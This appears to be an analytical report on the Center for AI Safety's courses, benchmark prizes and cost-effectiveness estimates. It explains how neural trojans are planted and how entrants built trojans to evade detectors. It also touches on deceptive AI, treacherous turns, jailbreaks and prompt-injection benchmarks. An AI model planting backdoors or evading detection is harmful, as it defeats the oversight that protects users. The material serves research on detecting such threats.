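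Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme, kept the selection process private so that later applicants could not game it, but he described the graduates in the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) report on the summer. Before the course, 90% of them had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, 66% had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had completed a reading group such as AGI Safety Fundamentals, Richard Ngo's course on the main ideas of the field. Few of the graduates can have been the unpersuaded ML researchers CAIS designed the course for.

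The programme began with two weeks of general ML and three of deep learning, the branch of ML that uses large neural networks. Introduction to ML Safety was scheduled for the next three weeks, followed by an optional project. CAIS had planned nine weeks, but the project ran over and the programme lasted ten. The deep learning material was so demanding that, by Woodside's estimate, students spent only about two weeks on safety.

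CAIS had told applicants to expect 30 to 40 hours of work a week, and many thought this was an exaggeration. Of the graduates, 47% reported spending more than 30 hours a week and 78% more than 20. Besides lectures and assignments, they attended a compulsory weekly discussion and, from partway through the summer, summarised and criticised research papers. They received $4,500, or $4,000 if they skipped the project.

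They also had weekly readings on broader questions, including the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith also gave a talk, as did Victoria Krakovna, David Krueger, Sam Bowman, Holden Karnofsky and others, though most talks drew only 15 to 20 students. A student who left after five weeks would have seen none of Hendrycks's safety lectures, but may well have read more about catastrophe than someone halfway through the course on their own. Woodside thought the readings were important because the online courses did not provide the same foundation. Any change in students' views over the summer may owe as much to the readings as to the lectures.

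Sixty-three students graduated and 41 dropped out.

### What the graduates reported

At the end of the course, CAIS gave all graduates an anonymous survey. To get the last of their stipend, they had to confirm on a separate form, under their own names, that they had completed it. The response rate was 100%.

The clearest result was that 44 of the 63 graduates (70%) said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem. One said it had made them think the problem was less important. The other 18 reported neither, so their views presumably stayed about the same.

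CAIS also asked graduates several questions about existential risk, including how probable they thought it was. Woodside concluded that many graduates were actively trying to work in AI safety and that the programme had made them more confident in that choice. The programme had reduced some students' desire to do safety research, but he did not consider this necessarily bad, since many had come to find out whether the work suited them and might contribute in some other way.

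None of these results is a measured change:

| Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| 44 graduates thought AI safety more important, and one thought it less | Change, as students recalled it |
| Many felt more confident about a career in AI safety, and some felt less desire for one | Change, as students recalled it |
| Estimates of the probability of existential risk | Belief at the end of the summer |
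| Steps towards a career in ML safety, taken already or likely within a year | Behaviour and plans at the end of the summer |
| Most would not have taken part without the stipend | Students' guess about what they would have done |
| Marks in the final exam | Measured performance, with no earlier exam for comparison |

Without figures from the first week, even the estimates of existential risk show little about how students' views changed. A graduate who put the risk above 50% in September might have given the same estimate in June.

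Students' recollections of how their views changed are some evidence, because people do sometimes know that they have changed their minds. But a student could honestly tick "more important" without thinking that catastrophe had become more likely. A hypothetical student might start and finish the course thinking there is a 10% chance that AI will end in disaster, but learn over the summer how little research there is on detecting deceptive models, and so decide that the problem deserves far more attention.

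Woodside checked whether the answers varied with gender, year of study or region. Students in their first two years were more likely than others to say the programme had made them feel suited to ML safety research, and students in the United States were less likely to. He found no significant pattern in which students had come to see AI safety as more important, or in which students put existential risk above 50%. But with 63 people, he could have detected only fairly large differences.

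### How far the 44 answers can be trusted

The 100% response rate covers graduates only. If none of the 41 dropouts came to think AI safety more important, the share among all 104 students would be 44/104, or about 42%. If all of them did, it would be 85/104, or about 82%. The true share is almost certainly between these extremes, but it is unclear whether counting only graduates makes the result too high or too low. The most common reasons students gave for leaving were personal, family or health problems (13 students) and wanting to spend time on other things (12). Another eight found the material harder or more time-consuming than they had expected. None of the listed reasons was disagreement with the arguments, though a student who found them unconvincing might well have decided to spend the summer on other things.

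The odds of dropping out were about 5.5 times as high for women as for men. This is a rough estimate, with an 80% confidence interval from 2.6 to 12.

A larger problem is that the course attracted people who were already interested. If 90% of the graduates had previous contact with effective altruism or AI safety, only about six had none. Even if all six were among the 44 who came to think AI safety more important, at least 38 of the 44 had previous contact. So the survey shows mainly that a summer of study strengthened the views of people who were already interested. It provides very little evidence of how the course would affect a robustness researcher who has never heard the case for existential risk, or has dismissed it. Selection might also hide some of the effect, because a student who already thought AI safety was the most important problem could hardly rate it any higher.

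The organisers wrote the questions and paid the students, which may have encouraged favourable answers. Anonymity must have reduced that pressure, and the stipend depended on students filling in the survey, not on their answers. Some may still have been generous to teachers they liked. Few of the graduates seem to have come only for the money without caring about the course. Five said the stipend was their main reason for taking part.

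CAIS had no comparison group, although it could have used the roughly 350 applicants it turned away. This matters slightly less than it would have a year later, because the students answered before ChatGPT came out. Other reading, or friends they made in effective altruism, could still have influenced them.

Comparing students with rejected applicants could have helped to measure the effect of the summer as a whole, but not the separate effect of discussing catastrophe. To measure that, CAIS would have needed a second class taught without Carlsmith's work, the material on treacherous turns or the last section of the course.

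### Woodside's own doubts

Woodside wrote that the results were "to a large extent" self-explanatory, but he acknowledged several weaknesses, including that a survey of graduates was biased towards people who had stayed. He called the follow-up survey, which CAIS planned for the following spring, "the real test of our program". It is unclear whether CAIS carried it out. CAIS later used a model to estimate the programme's value, but this does not replace a survey of the students.

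He also thought the programme should have included more counterarguments, and said he would now add those of Katja Grace, a researcher who has set out objections to the case for existential risk. This is perhaps his most important caveat for interpreting the 44 answers. A ratio of 44 to one is less surprising if students spent the summer reading one side of a debate, and some of the 44 might have answered differently after a week with a capable critic. But students had to criticise the papers they read as well as summarise them, so the programme did not simply reward agreement.

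The stipend had side effects. Woodside and his colleagues suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and at least two seemed to have enrolled intending to copy every assignment. Woodside admitted he had not expected this of people involved in effective altruism. He still considered the stipend worthwhile, because most graduates said they could not have taken part without it.

The comments Woodside chose to publish are mostly about knowledge, confidence and careers. One graduate had started planning a reading group on ML safety, and another guessed that the programme had sped up their learning by at least a year. Only one student came close to describing a change in belief, saying they felt "far more open to rigorously considering ideas that make me uncomfortable". If existential risk was one of those ideas, this is the kind of change CAIS hoped for, but it is a single, selected comment.

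### Shorter courses for people with jobs and lectures to attend

As far as the public record shows, CAIS never repeated the full-time format. In autumn 2022 it ran an eight-week version that took about five hours a week and paid $1,000 to students who finished and were allowed to work in the United States. According to *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*, students could choose between an introductory track, where newcomers would learn about the debate over existential risk alongside the technical research, and an advanced track for people who already understood that debate and wanted to start contributing.

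This division could have corrected the summer survey's main weakness by showing newcomers' responses separately from those of people who had already read the arguments. CAIS does not seem to have published results for either track.

The version that ran from February to April 2023 was similar but paid $500. Its notice, *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, again lists existential risk as the last topic and describes the intended audience as people with an ML background who want a research career in AI safety. The *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* that summer had the same aim. Both notices appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, so CAIS was again recruiting mainly among people with some interest in the subject, although the courses could also reach ML researchers through other channels.

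About 100 students, researchers and engineers took part in the two cohorts of 2023. The Center for AI Safety wrote in a newsletter that the courses had "onboarded" them to AI safety, which could mean anything from watching the lectures to changing careers. The newsletter included survey results for the center's computing cluster and for a workshop on law, but none for the course.

### A textbook that begins with catastrophe

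CAIS then addressed a wider public with a textbook. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) treats AI safety as a problem for society as a whole and draws on engineering and economics as well as ML. CAIS put the book online months before Taylor & Francis published it in December 2024.

*AISN #36* shows that the first chapter is an overview of catastrophic risks. Hendrycks sorts them into four groups: people may use AI to cause harm deliberately, competition may push companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, organisations may cause accidents through human error and complexity, and AI systems may escape control. He illustrates the dangers with stories of how each might unfold. The older course did not give a comparable account until nearly the end.

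The online course based on the book has a slightly different order. In the version that ran from July to October 2024, described in *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, participants spent the first week of the curriculum on how AI works and the second on catastrophic risks. They had small-group discussions for nine weeks, including one week to get to know each other, and then spent four weeks on a project of their own. One project CAIS suggested was to criticise a claim about AI safety they disagreed with, which partly supplies the counterarguments that Woodside had missed in 2022. The course was free and required no technical background, and people who finished it got a certificate.

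According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), 240 people took part, over twice as many as joined the ML courses the year before. This appears to be the latest enrolment figure CAIS has published. The course continued in 2025, and Edson invited political scientists to join the summer cohort in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (2025). In a later notice, Edson announced another cohort, running from 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026.

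There is little outcome data for these cohorts. CAIS has published a selection of *Featured Projects* by participants in the spring and summer of 2025. The best ones included a method for judging how far to trust benchmark scores, a study of whether China might centralise its computing power, and a tool for detecting when someone has hijacked a group of cooperating AI agents. These projects suggest that some participants could do serious work by the end of the course, but CAIS picked them as the best, and they don't show what the participants believed about extinction. There seem to be no published surveys of participants' beliefs before or after the course from 2025 or 2026.

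CAIS put the main discussion of catastrophe at the end of its older course for ML researchers, whom it didn't expect to be especially open to the idea, and in the second week of its later course for a general audience. Because the audiences differed, the earlier placement doesn't show that ML researchers had become more willing to listen. CAIS was willing to let experienced participants skip the first two weeks in an advanced track, so it evidently regarded the overview of catastrophic risks as introductory material. It still lists the older course among its resources for students who want to study ML safety.

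## Benchmark and competition prizes: what entrants did for the money and afterwards

The competitions are better evidence of what people will work on than of whether they worry about existential risk, because entrants could download the data and win money while ignoring the subject. Students on the ML Safety course, by contrast, would have heard at least part of the case for existential risk.

A benchmark can redirect a field because it turns a vague aim into a score. Two people who try to find out whether an AI system is hiding its intentions cannot tell who did better. If the task is to decide which of 1,000 networks contain a hidden behaviour, a doctoral student can start at once, and a reviewer can see which method is ahead without caring why the problem matters. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper mostly by CAIS researchers, opens with the computer scientist David Patterson's remark that "for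 better or worse, benchmarks shape a field", and describes a benchmark as an implicit competition that affects where effort and funding go.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge ran from July to early November 2022 as part of that year's NeurIPS. A network with a trojan might, for example, read traffic signs correctly except that it labels any sign with a certain speckled sticker "speed limit 80". The sticker is the trigger and "speed limit 80" is the target label. An attacker can plant this behaviour by adding the speckled pattern to some of the training pictures and labelling them all "speed limit 80", or by uploading a doctored network to a model-sharing website.

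In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe training 3,000 image classifiers, half of them with trojans, for the competition's main task. They divided these equally into training, validation and test sets. The classifiers recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs, or everyday objects and animals. Entrants were told which training networks had trojans, but never saw a trigger, and had to score how suspicious each test network was. To make the task harder, the organisers inserted trojans by adjusting clean networks while keeping them otherwise similar to clean ones. They also barred entrants from training more networks, so that teams with a lot of computing power would have no advantage.

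The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen network with a trojan gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

Three other tasks ran at the same time. In one, entrants identified the target label of a network known to have a trojan. In another, they predicted the location and shape of the trigger, and their score was the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two covered. In the third, they trained 200 networks with trojans that worked at least 97% of the time and tried to get them past the organisers' detectors. In a final round, the organisers challenged everyone to detect trojans made with one of the top three attacks.

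Open Philanthropy provided the competition's $50,000 in prizes. The sums below are from the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* page, and the baselines are the organisers' best results with existing methods.

| Task | First prize | Measure | Baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect trojans | $10,000 | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the target label | $5,000 | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
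| Locate the trigger | $5,000 | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Hide trojans | $5,000 | Highest AUROC of the organisers' detectors (lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Detect hidden trojans (final round) | $3,000 | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 made a total of 1,210 submissions. Entrants beat the existing methods at every task and came close to perfect scores at most of them. In the final round, one of the three existing detectors scored 60% and the other two did no better than guessing, while the best new ones made no mistakes. Mazeika and his colleagues concluded that trojans that evade current detectors may still be easy to find with future ones.

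The result of the hiding task needs a correction because the organisers rewarded teams for pushing AUROC as low as possible, even below 50%. Reversing the scores of a detector with an AUROC of 20% raises its AUROC to 80%, so entrants had a reason to make trojans that were easy to detect once the scores were reversed. When the organisers allowed for this, they found that the winning methods still beat the organisers' own trojans.

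### How the winners found trojans

On the competition's website, the organisers suggested that mastering trojan detection would probably require some understanding of what goes on inside a network, which they called one of the great questions of the time. Exness, the team that won the main task, instead calculated summary statistics of the numbers in each layer of a network and trained a simple model on them to tell networks with trojans from those without.

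This was a legitimate success, and a rather surprising one given how large the networks are. The organisers took it as good news for defenders that planting a trojan seems to leave such a detectable trace. But the method worked because Exness had hundreds of networks already labelled as clean or trojaned. Nobody has a comparable collection of AI systems that are secretly planning to deceive people, each paired with an honest counterpart. The organisers did offer an extra $500 for the best method that used fewer than 50 training networks. That condition was closer to the real difficulty, but the award was a small part of the prize fund.

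The competition therefore got people to work on a problem and produced better methods for it, as the founders had hoped a benchmark would. How much those methods would help against a deceptive AI system depends on how closely such a system resembles a network with a planted trojan.

### The treacherous turn under "Why participate?"

The organisers did tell entrants about that resemblance. In the "Why participate?" section of the Trojan Detection Challenge's home page, they discuss the security of ML systems first and then the future. They warn, as the 2021 agenda did, that AI systems might learn to deceive people, and add that deceptive systems could one day bypass human control. They then write that "Neural Trojans are the closest modern analogue to the risk of treacherous turns". The page also links to the ML Safety course's lectures on monitoring.

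Entrants could therefore see the link on the competition's own page, without having to visit a forum for people already worried about AI. The organisers could have added the passage after the competition closed, since the page has news from as late as February 2023, but advice on why to participate would have been little use by then.

The rules and scoring did not depend on it, though. On the NeurIPS website, Mazeika and colleagues described trojans as a growing security concern for ML systems. In their report on the results, they suggested using detectors to scan websites where people share models, and did not mention AI systems that deceive people of their own accord. The workshop's two descriptions differed in the same way, but here every entrant could read the more explicit version.

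### What the entrants did next

The money was probably not the only attraction. $50,000 divided among the 70 teams that submitted something comes to about $700 each, which is poor pay for a competition that lasted more than three months. The organisers also invited first-place teams to co-author the report and give a talk at NeurIPS. People in Russia could compete for these rewards even though the organisers could not send them money. Most entrants presumably liked the problem, wanted the recognition or were already working on trojans.

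There is little evidence of what entrants did afterwards. Eight of the competition report's authors are not among the organisers listed by NeurIPS and were presumably members of winning teams. One of them, Pavel Pleskov, also co-wrote the organisers' companion paper on hard-to-detect trojans. This suggests he was interested in more than the leaderboard, although it is unclear whether the collaboration grew out of the competition.

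The second Trojan Detection Competition, in 2023, drew nearly three times as many submissions as the first, so the topic still attracted interest. Nobody seems to have published a count of teams that entered both times, and such a count would show only how many returned for another prize. A better test of the competitions' lasting effect would be to compare how many entrants and how many similar researchers who never entered worked on trojans when no prize was offered.

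No one seems to have asked entrants what they thought of the treacherous turn, though CAIS later estimated the competition's benefit with a model.

### The prize that named existential risk

The 2022 benchmark-ideas competition was much more direct about its purpose. The Center for AI Safety announced that it was ultimately looking for ideas that would motivate or advance "research that reduces existential risks from AI", and it referred entrants to *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* for examples. Entrants only had to explain briefly what the benchmark would measure and how somebody could build it; they did not need a dataset or code. Hendrycks, Paul Christiano and Collin Burns were the judges. Individual prizes were to be between $50,000 and $100,000, so a single winning write-up could have earned as much as the entire prize fund of the Trojan Detection Challenge.

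This competition could have been a fairly good source of evidence, because entrants would have had to think about how a measurement bears on existential risk, and researchers with no previous interest in the subject had a large incentive to try. One forum reader liked the competition for this reason, commenting that the main attraction of prizes was that they could turn effective altruists' money into useful work by people outside the movement. The reader thought earlier prizes had produced little such work, perhaps because they were too small.

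The organisers planned to accept entries until August 2023, but the competition ended early. Oliver Z of CAIS wrote on the forum that "due to the FTX Collapse, the competition was no longer funded".

Two other competitions from the same period were about skills that an AI system might use to make better decisions. The ML Safety Newsletter, CAIS's digest for ML researchers, announced both in 2022:

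- The forecasting competition had $625,000 in prizes, the largest sum of any of these competitions. Entrants had to improve on Autocast, a benchmark that tests how well models predict world events. A typical question was whether North Korea would launch an intercontinental missile before 2023. A warm-up round worth $100,000 was to end in February 2023.
- The uncertainty competition had $100,000 in prizes for models that recognise when a moral question is ambiguous. Such a model could proceed cautiously or ask a person to step in. Submissions for its first round were open until the end of May 2023.

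The newsletter justified the first competition on the grounds that forecasts are valuable for policy, and the second on the grounds that ML systems already make decisions with ethical consequences. It did not connect either competition to existential risk, although the Autocast paper had an x-risk sheet with an argument about war and AI weapons. It is unclear who won either competition, or whether the organisers paid out all the prize money.

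### SafeBench

CAIS returned to benchmark prizes in March 2024, with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. This time it asked for finished work. According to CAIS, entrants without a paper could submit a thorough write-up, but they had to include source code. Entries closed in February 2025. The AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reported nearly a hundred submissions and eight winners, three of whom received $50,000 each and five $20,000 each.

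The four categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and "safety applications", which replaced systemic safety. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to evaluate the measurements. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, an online directory of prizes, has a longer list that adds fine-grained results, an appropriate level of difficulty and working code. Neither list mentions catastrophe or existential risk. A judge could have counted progress towards preventing either catastrophe or fraud as "beneficial".

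Entrants normally had to publish their data, but CAIS would decide case by case whether to release datasets on dangerous capabilities. This rule suggests that the organisers were thinking about severe harm.

In 2022 CAIS asked for benchmarks that would help to reduce existential risk, but in 2024 it asked for benchmarks that were good for safety, and it did not explain the change. A new sponsor may have been part of the reason, or CAIS may have thought the broader wording would attract more entries. The competition that most directly required entrants to think about existential risk collapsed with FTX, and CAIS completed one without that requirement.

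Three of the winners give an idea of what the judges rewarded:

- Cybench tests whether AI systems can carry out cyberattack exercises. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes tasks such as cracking encrypted messages and finding weaknesses in websites. Each task has smaller steps, so researchers can see where a system gets stuck.
- AgentDojo, by the company Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich, tests AI agents that use tools such as email. It measures whether an agent still does its job, and whether it stays secure, while somebody attacks it. Invariant Labs described SafeBench as a competition for benchmarks that help to reduce "potential AI harm".
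- BackdoorLLM is about hidden triggers in language models, so trojans were still winning prizes three years after the first challenge. Maxim AI's *SafeBench 2025's top picks* (2025), a company blog post, lists it with the other two.

It is unclear how much the winners wrote about catastrophe in their papers. All three subjects matter both to people who worry about existential risk and to people who only want secure software, so a winning entry is weak evidence of which group the winners belong to.

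Researchers have used at least two of these benchmarks a good deal. Stanford Law School lists Anthropic and the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security among Cybench's users. *BountyBench* (2025), a paper on a later benchmark, says that Cybench was the only open-source cybersecurity benchmark in the two institutes' joint pre-release test of a model. It also mentions Cybench's use in Anthropic's safety report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both uses came before CAIS announced the winners in April 2025, so the prize cannot have caused them. AgentDojo had also been presented by then, at NeurIPS 2024.

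The prize may still have encouraged people to build these benchmarks, since CAIS opened the competition about a year before the deadline. But a competition for finished work tends to reward people who would have done the work anyway. The cancelled 2022 competition asked only for ideas, so it was perhaps a better way to find people who had not yet started.

### A check on the benchmark strategy

A badly chosen benchmark can misdirect research. *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren, Hendrycks and others, investigated the concern that a "safety" benchmark may measure general ability, in which case a company can improve its safety score just by training a larger model. Hendrycks had argued in 2022 that researchers should watch the balance between safety and capabilities, and *Safetywashing* measured that balance for dozens of models.

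The researchers first recorded the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each test to have mean 0 and variance 1, which gave a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each test.

Next, they looked for the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. Statisticians call the list of weights the first principal component, *PC*₁. The capabilities score of model *i* is then

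capabilities scoreᵢ = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

A test gets more weight the more closely models' scores on it correlate with their scores on the other tests. The resulting single score captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models.

Finally, they ranked the same models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 100% if the two rankings are the same and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They arranged every safety measure so that a higher score meant a safer model. For comparison, ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

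| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, for research on supervising very capable AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowing what people consider moral | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Resisting older, fixed collections of tricky text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that users prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
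| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get round a model's refusals | Three types of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not seeking power in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −46.1% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. Models that know more tend to do better on questions about morality, for example, but are also more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers suggested that scores on tests of knowledge generally rise with ability, while scores on tests of behaviour often don't, but they warned against relying on this rule without measuring the correlation.

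Sometimes the choice of measure makes all the difference. A common way to assess calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is the Brier score, in which lower is better. In simplified form, for a model that is right with probability *a* and always states confidence *c*, it has two parts:

Brier score = (*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The first part of the Brier score is the squared calibration error. For a model that is right more than half the time, the second part shrinks as accuracy rises. For example, a model that answers with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is right 95% of the time, but its confidence is 85%. Its score is 0.01 + 0.0475 ≈ 0.06, which is much better despite its worse calibration. Among chat models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with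 accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first part alone.

Ren and his colleagues observed that researchers may present capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. A prize for safety benchmarks has the same weakness. It could attract people without changing their opinions or the substance of their research. Ren's team did not test whether this had happened in CAIS's own competitions. They left trojans, anomaly detection and transparency out of the study because those areas lacked well-established benchmarks.

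### Objections and later results

When adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarised the study on LessWrong in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, readers questioned the method. One reader objected that the correlations describe the models that companies happen to have built. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, which could produce a correlation even if ability itself does nothing for safety. If companies start removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the strongly negative correlation for weapons could become positive. Someone could also choose a set of models that makes a favourite benchmark look independent of ability. The post's authors had already noted in it that correlations may change as models improve. In reply to the reader, adamk agreed that the correlations don't prove a causal connection, but defended them as a practical starting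 point for working out which problems will persist in larger models.

Another reader pointed out that a correlation doesn't show how much a score improves. A benchmark might rank models exactly by ability with only one point between the best and worst, a difference that would be of little use in a company's advertising. adamk largely accepted this.

Differences between two versions of *Safetywashing* support the first objection. The NeurIPS 2024 version, which used somewhat different models and capability tests from the other, reports a correlation of 29% for one test of social bias among chat models. The other version reports −37.3%. Both figures are low by the paper's standard, so its conclusion about that test still holds, but the sign evidently means little. The larger correlations were more stable, with ETHICS at 80% in one version and 82.2% in the other.

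Later research has partly confirmed the finding about behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to act dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. Some of the most capable models were among the least safe. The researchers measured ability by a public ranking based on users' votes. Ren and his colleagues had examined the same ranking as a test of alignment and concluded that it mostly tracked ability, so the two studies partly agree on what it measures.

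In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 to examine four benchmarks for AI agents, including AgentDojo and R-Judge. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether the behaviour was unsafe. Models' main scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a standard knowledge test, but the share of harmless records they correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16 with the same test. The latter correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models.

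They also found that a program could do respectably on R-Judge without reading anything. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that get an alarm). If 52.7% of the records are unsafe and the program always answers "unsafe", its precision is 0.527 and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

Five of 21 real models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A prize for the highest F1 would give their developers an incentive to make them worse at telling the two apart.

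The benchmarks also ranked different models as safest, as one would expect of tests that measure different things. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has inserted into its material, but Wang and colleagues had AgentDojo results for only five models, too few to tell whether the two benchmarks rank models in the same order.

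## CAIS's own estimates of how far its programmes shifted research

In July 2023 CAIS published estimates of how far its programmes would change what people studied, although nobody seems to have tracked the competition entrants' later careers. The estimates came from cost-effectiveness models that CAIS had commissioned, which compare the research participants would do with and without a programme. Hendrycks gave general guidance early on and made a few sanity checks later. CAIS warned that it did not necessarily endorse all of the numbers.

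*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers the Trojan Detection Challenge, the NeurIPS workshop and a social event at NeurIPS. A companion analysis covers programmes for students. Both measure research, not beliefs, so a researcher who began studying trojans for the prize money counts as much as one who did so out of fear of extinction.

### The quality-adjusted research year

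CAIS measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the ML community. The scientist is at peak productivity, stays in AI, does the work now, and studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. A year of work that differs from this standard counts as more or less than one QARY.

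To estimate what a participant will produce over a career, the modellers multiplied seven factors and added up the results over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) d*t*

Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour's work by one type of researcher compared with an hour by a research scientist. A professor's hour counts as 10, and an engineer's or a PhD student's as 0.1. A PhD student's expected value rises to about 0.67 after graduation, because some graduates become scientists or professors. Relevance compares research topics in the same way. Robustness counts as 1, trojans as 10, power-averseness as 100, and much other ML research as close to 0. These weights are CAIS's opinions about which research matters.

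The benefit of a programme is the QARYs its participants produce with it minus those they would have produced without it. Its cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

The modellers began with a hypothetical programme that costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers. Without it, all of them would spend 60 years on research with no relevance to safety, but the programme gives each a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. If the other factors all equal 1, each researcher adds 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs. The programme therefore adds 60 QARYs for $0.1 million, or 600 per $1 million. If the chance were 0.1%, it would produce 60 per $1 million.

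### Three programmes and two baselines

For comparison, the modellers also estimated the value of simply paying someone to do safety research.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Baseline: fund a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
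| Baseline: fund a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

According to these figures, a social event that cost $5,200 was worth nearly twice as much as a year of a scientist's work that cost almost a hundred times more. The modellers thought that a social would be hard to expand, while a larger prize or workshop could make use of more money, so they didn't conclude that CAIS should hold only socials.

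The baselines are higher than they look because both assume an exceptional researcher. The hypothetical scientist is ten times as able as the average ML researcher and works on trojans instead of something irrelevant, which gives 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs. Small deductions for productivity and time reduce this to 84. The PhD student is equally able, but each hour counts for a tenth as much, students are about half as productive as they will be at their peak, and the later years are discounted.

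The main advantage of CAIS's programmes was their low cost per person: about $15 at the social, $200 at the workshop and $300 in the competition. They also had an advantage in duration, because the modellers assumed that the benefits of funding a scientist end with the funding, while people who went to the social would do slightly more relevant research for the rest of their careers. It is hard to see why a scientist paid to work on trojans for a year should be less likely to continue with safety research than someone who attended a social.

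### Where the social's 150 QARYs come from

The modellers counted anyone who stayed at the social for more than five minutes. A reader who ran the published code found an average of about 310 attendees, equivalent to 680 research scientists because each professor counts as ten. The reader also found that the average relevance of their later research was assumed to rise from 0.206 to 0.2574, or by about 0.05. These numbers are enough to reproduce the result:

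680 scientist-equivalents × 60 years × 0.0514 ≈ 2,100 QARYs

This matches the modellers' own figure before they adjusted for time, changes in productivity, and people leaving AI. These adjustments reduce it by a factor of about 14, to 150.

Most of that reduction comes from the time discount. The modellers treated research a year from now as 20% less valuable than research today, so a year of work done eight years from now counts for about a sixth of a year. They reasoned that new areas of ML often grow exponentially, and that a person who joins a field of three researchers can influence it far more than one who joins a field of 300. They acknowledged that others might prefer later research because more advanced models will be available to study. The discount hardly affects how the three professional programmes compare, since all three aim to change research straight away.

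The rise of 0.05 is more important and much harder to justify. The reader traced it to a line of code, 0.2 × 3 + (2/10) × 100, which equals 20.6. The modellers then divided this total among 400 attendees. The reader took this to mean that 103 people had each gained 0.2, and asked where the number came from. It is unclear whether anyone at CAIS answered.

The modellers explained elsewhere that they estimated how much research went into each topic and multiplied it by the topic's relevance. Another possible reading, then, is that the 100 is the relevance of a highly valued topic such as power-averseness, and the 2/10 is the amount of research that moved to it. On that reading, the modellers guessed that, out of 400 people, the equivalent of a fifth of one researcher switched to such a topic. This could happen, because a conversation at a party can start a valuable collaboration, but about 97%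 of the social's estimated benefit would depend on that guess.

The two attendance figures also don't match. If the total gain of 20.6 is right and only about 310 people came, the average gain should be larger, and the social would be worth roughly 190 QARYs instead of 150. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about the gain.

### What happens if the shift is smaller

Because the model multiplies its factors, the social's benefit rises and falls in proportion to the assumed change in research.

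| Assumed rise in relevance | QARYs from the social | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.051, as published | 150 | 29,000 |
| Half of that | 75 | About 14,000 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |

The social would still beat the scientist baseline if the true shift were a hundred times smaller than the modellers assumed, so the comparison depends mainly on whether the event had any lasting effect on what people studied. The model provides no evidence of that, because the modellers assumed the effect as an input.

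For the Trojan Detection Challenge, they assumed that scientists, professors and PhD students who entered had already been doing half of their research on trojans (relevance 10) and half on topics with a tenth of the relevance of robustness (0.1). That gives an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05. They then assumed that the competition would move 2% of these people's later research to trojans. Since half of it was there already, the average rises only slightly:

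5.05 + 0.02 × (10 − 5.05) ≈ 5.15

CAIS expected no lasting change among engineers, who made up a much larger share of the entrants than of the attendees at the social or the workshop.

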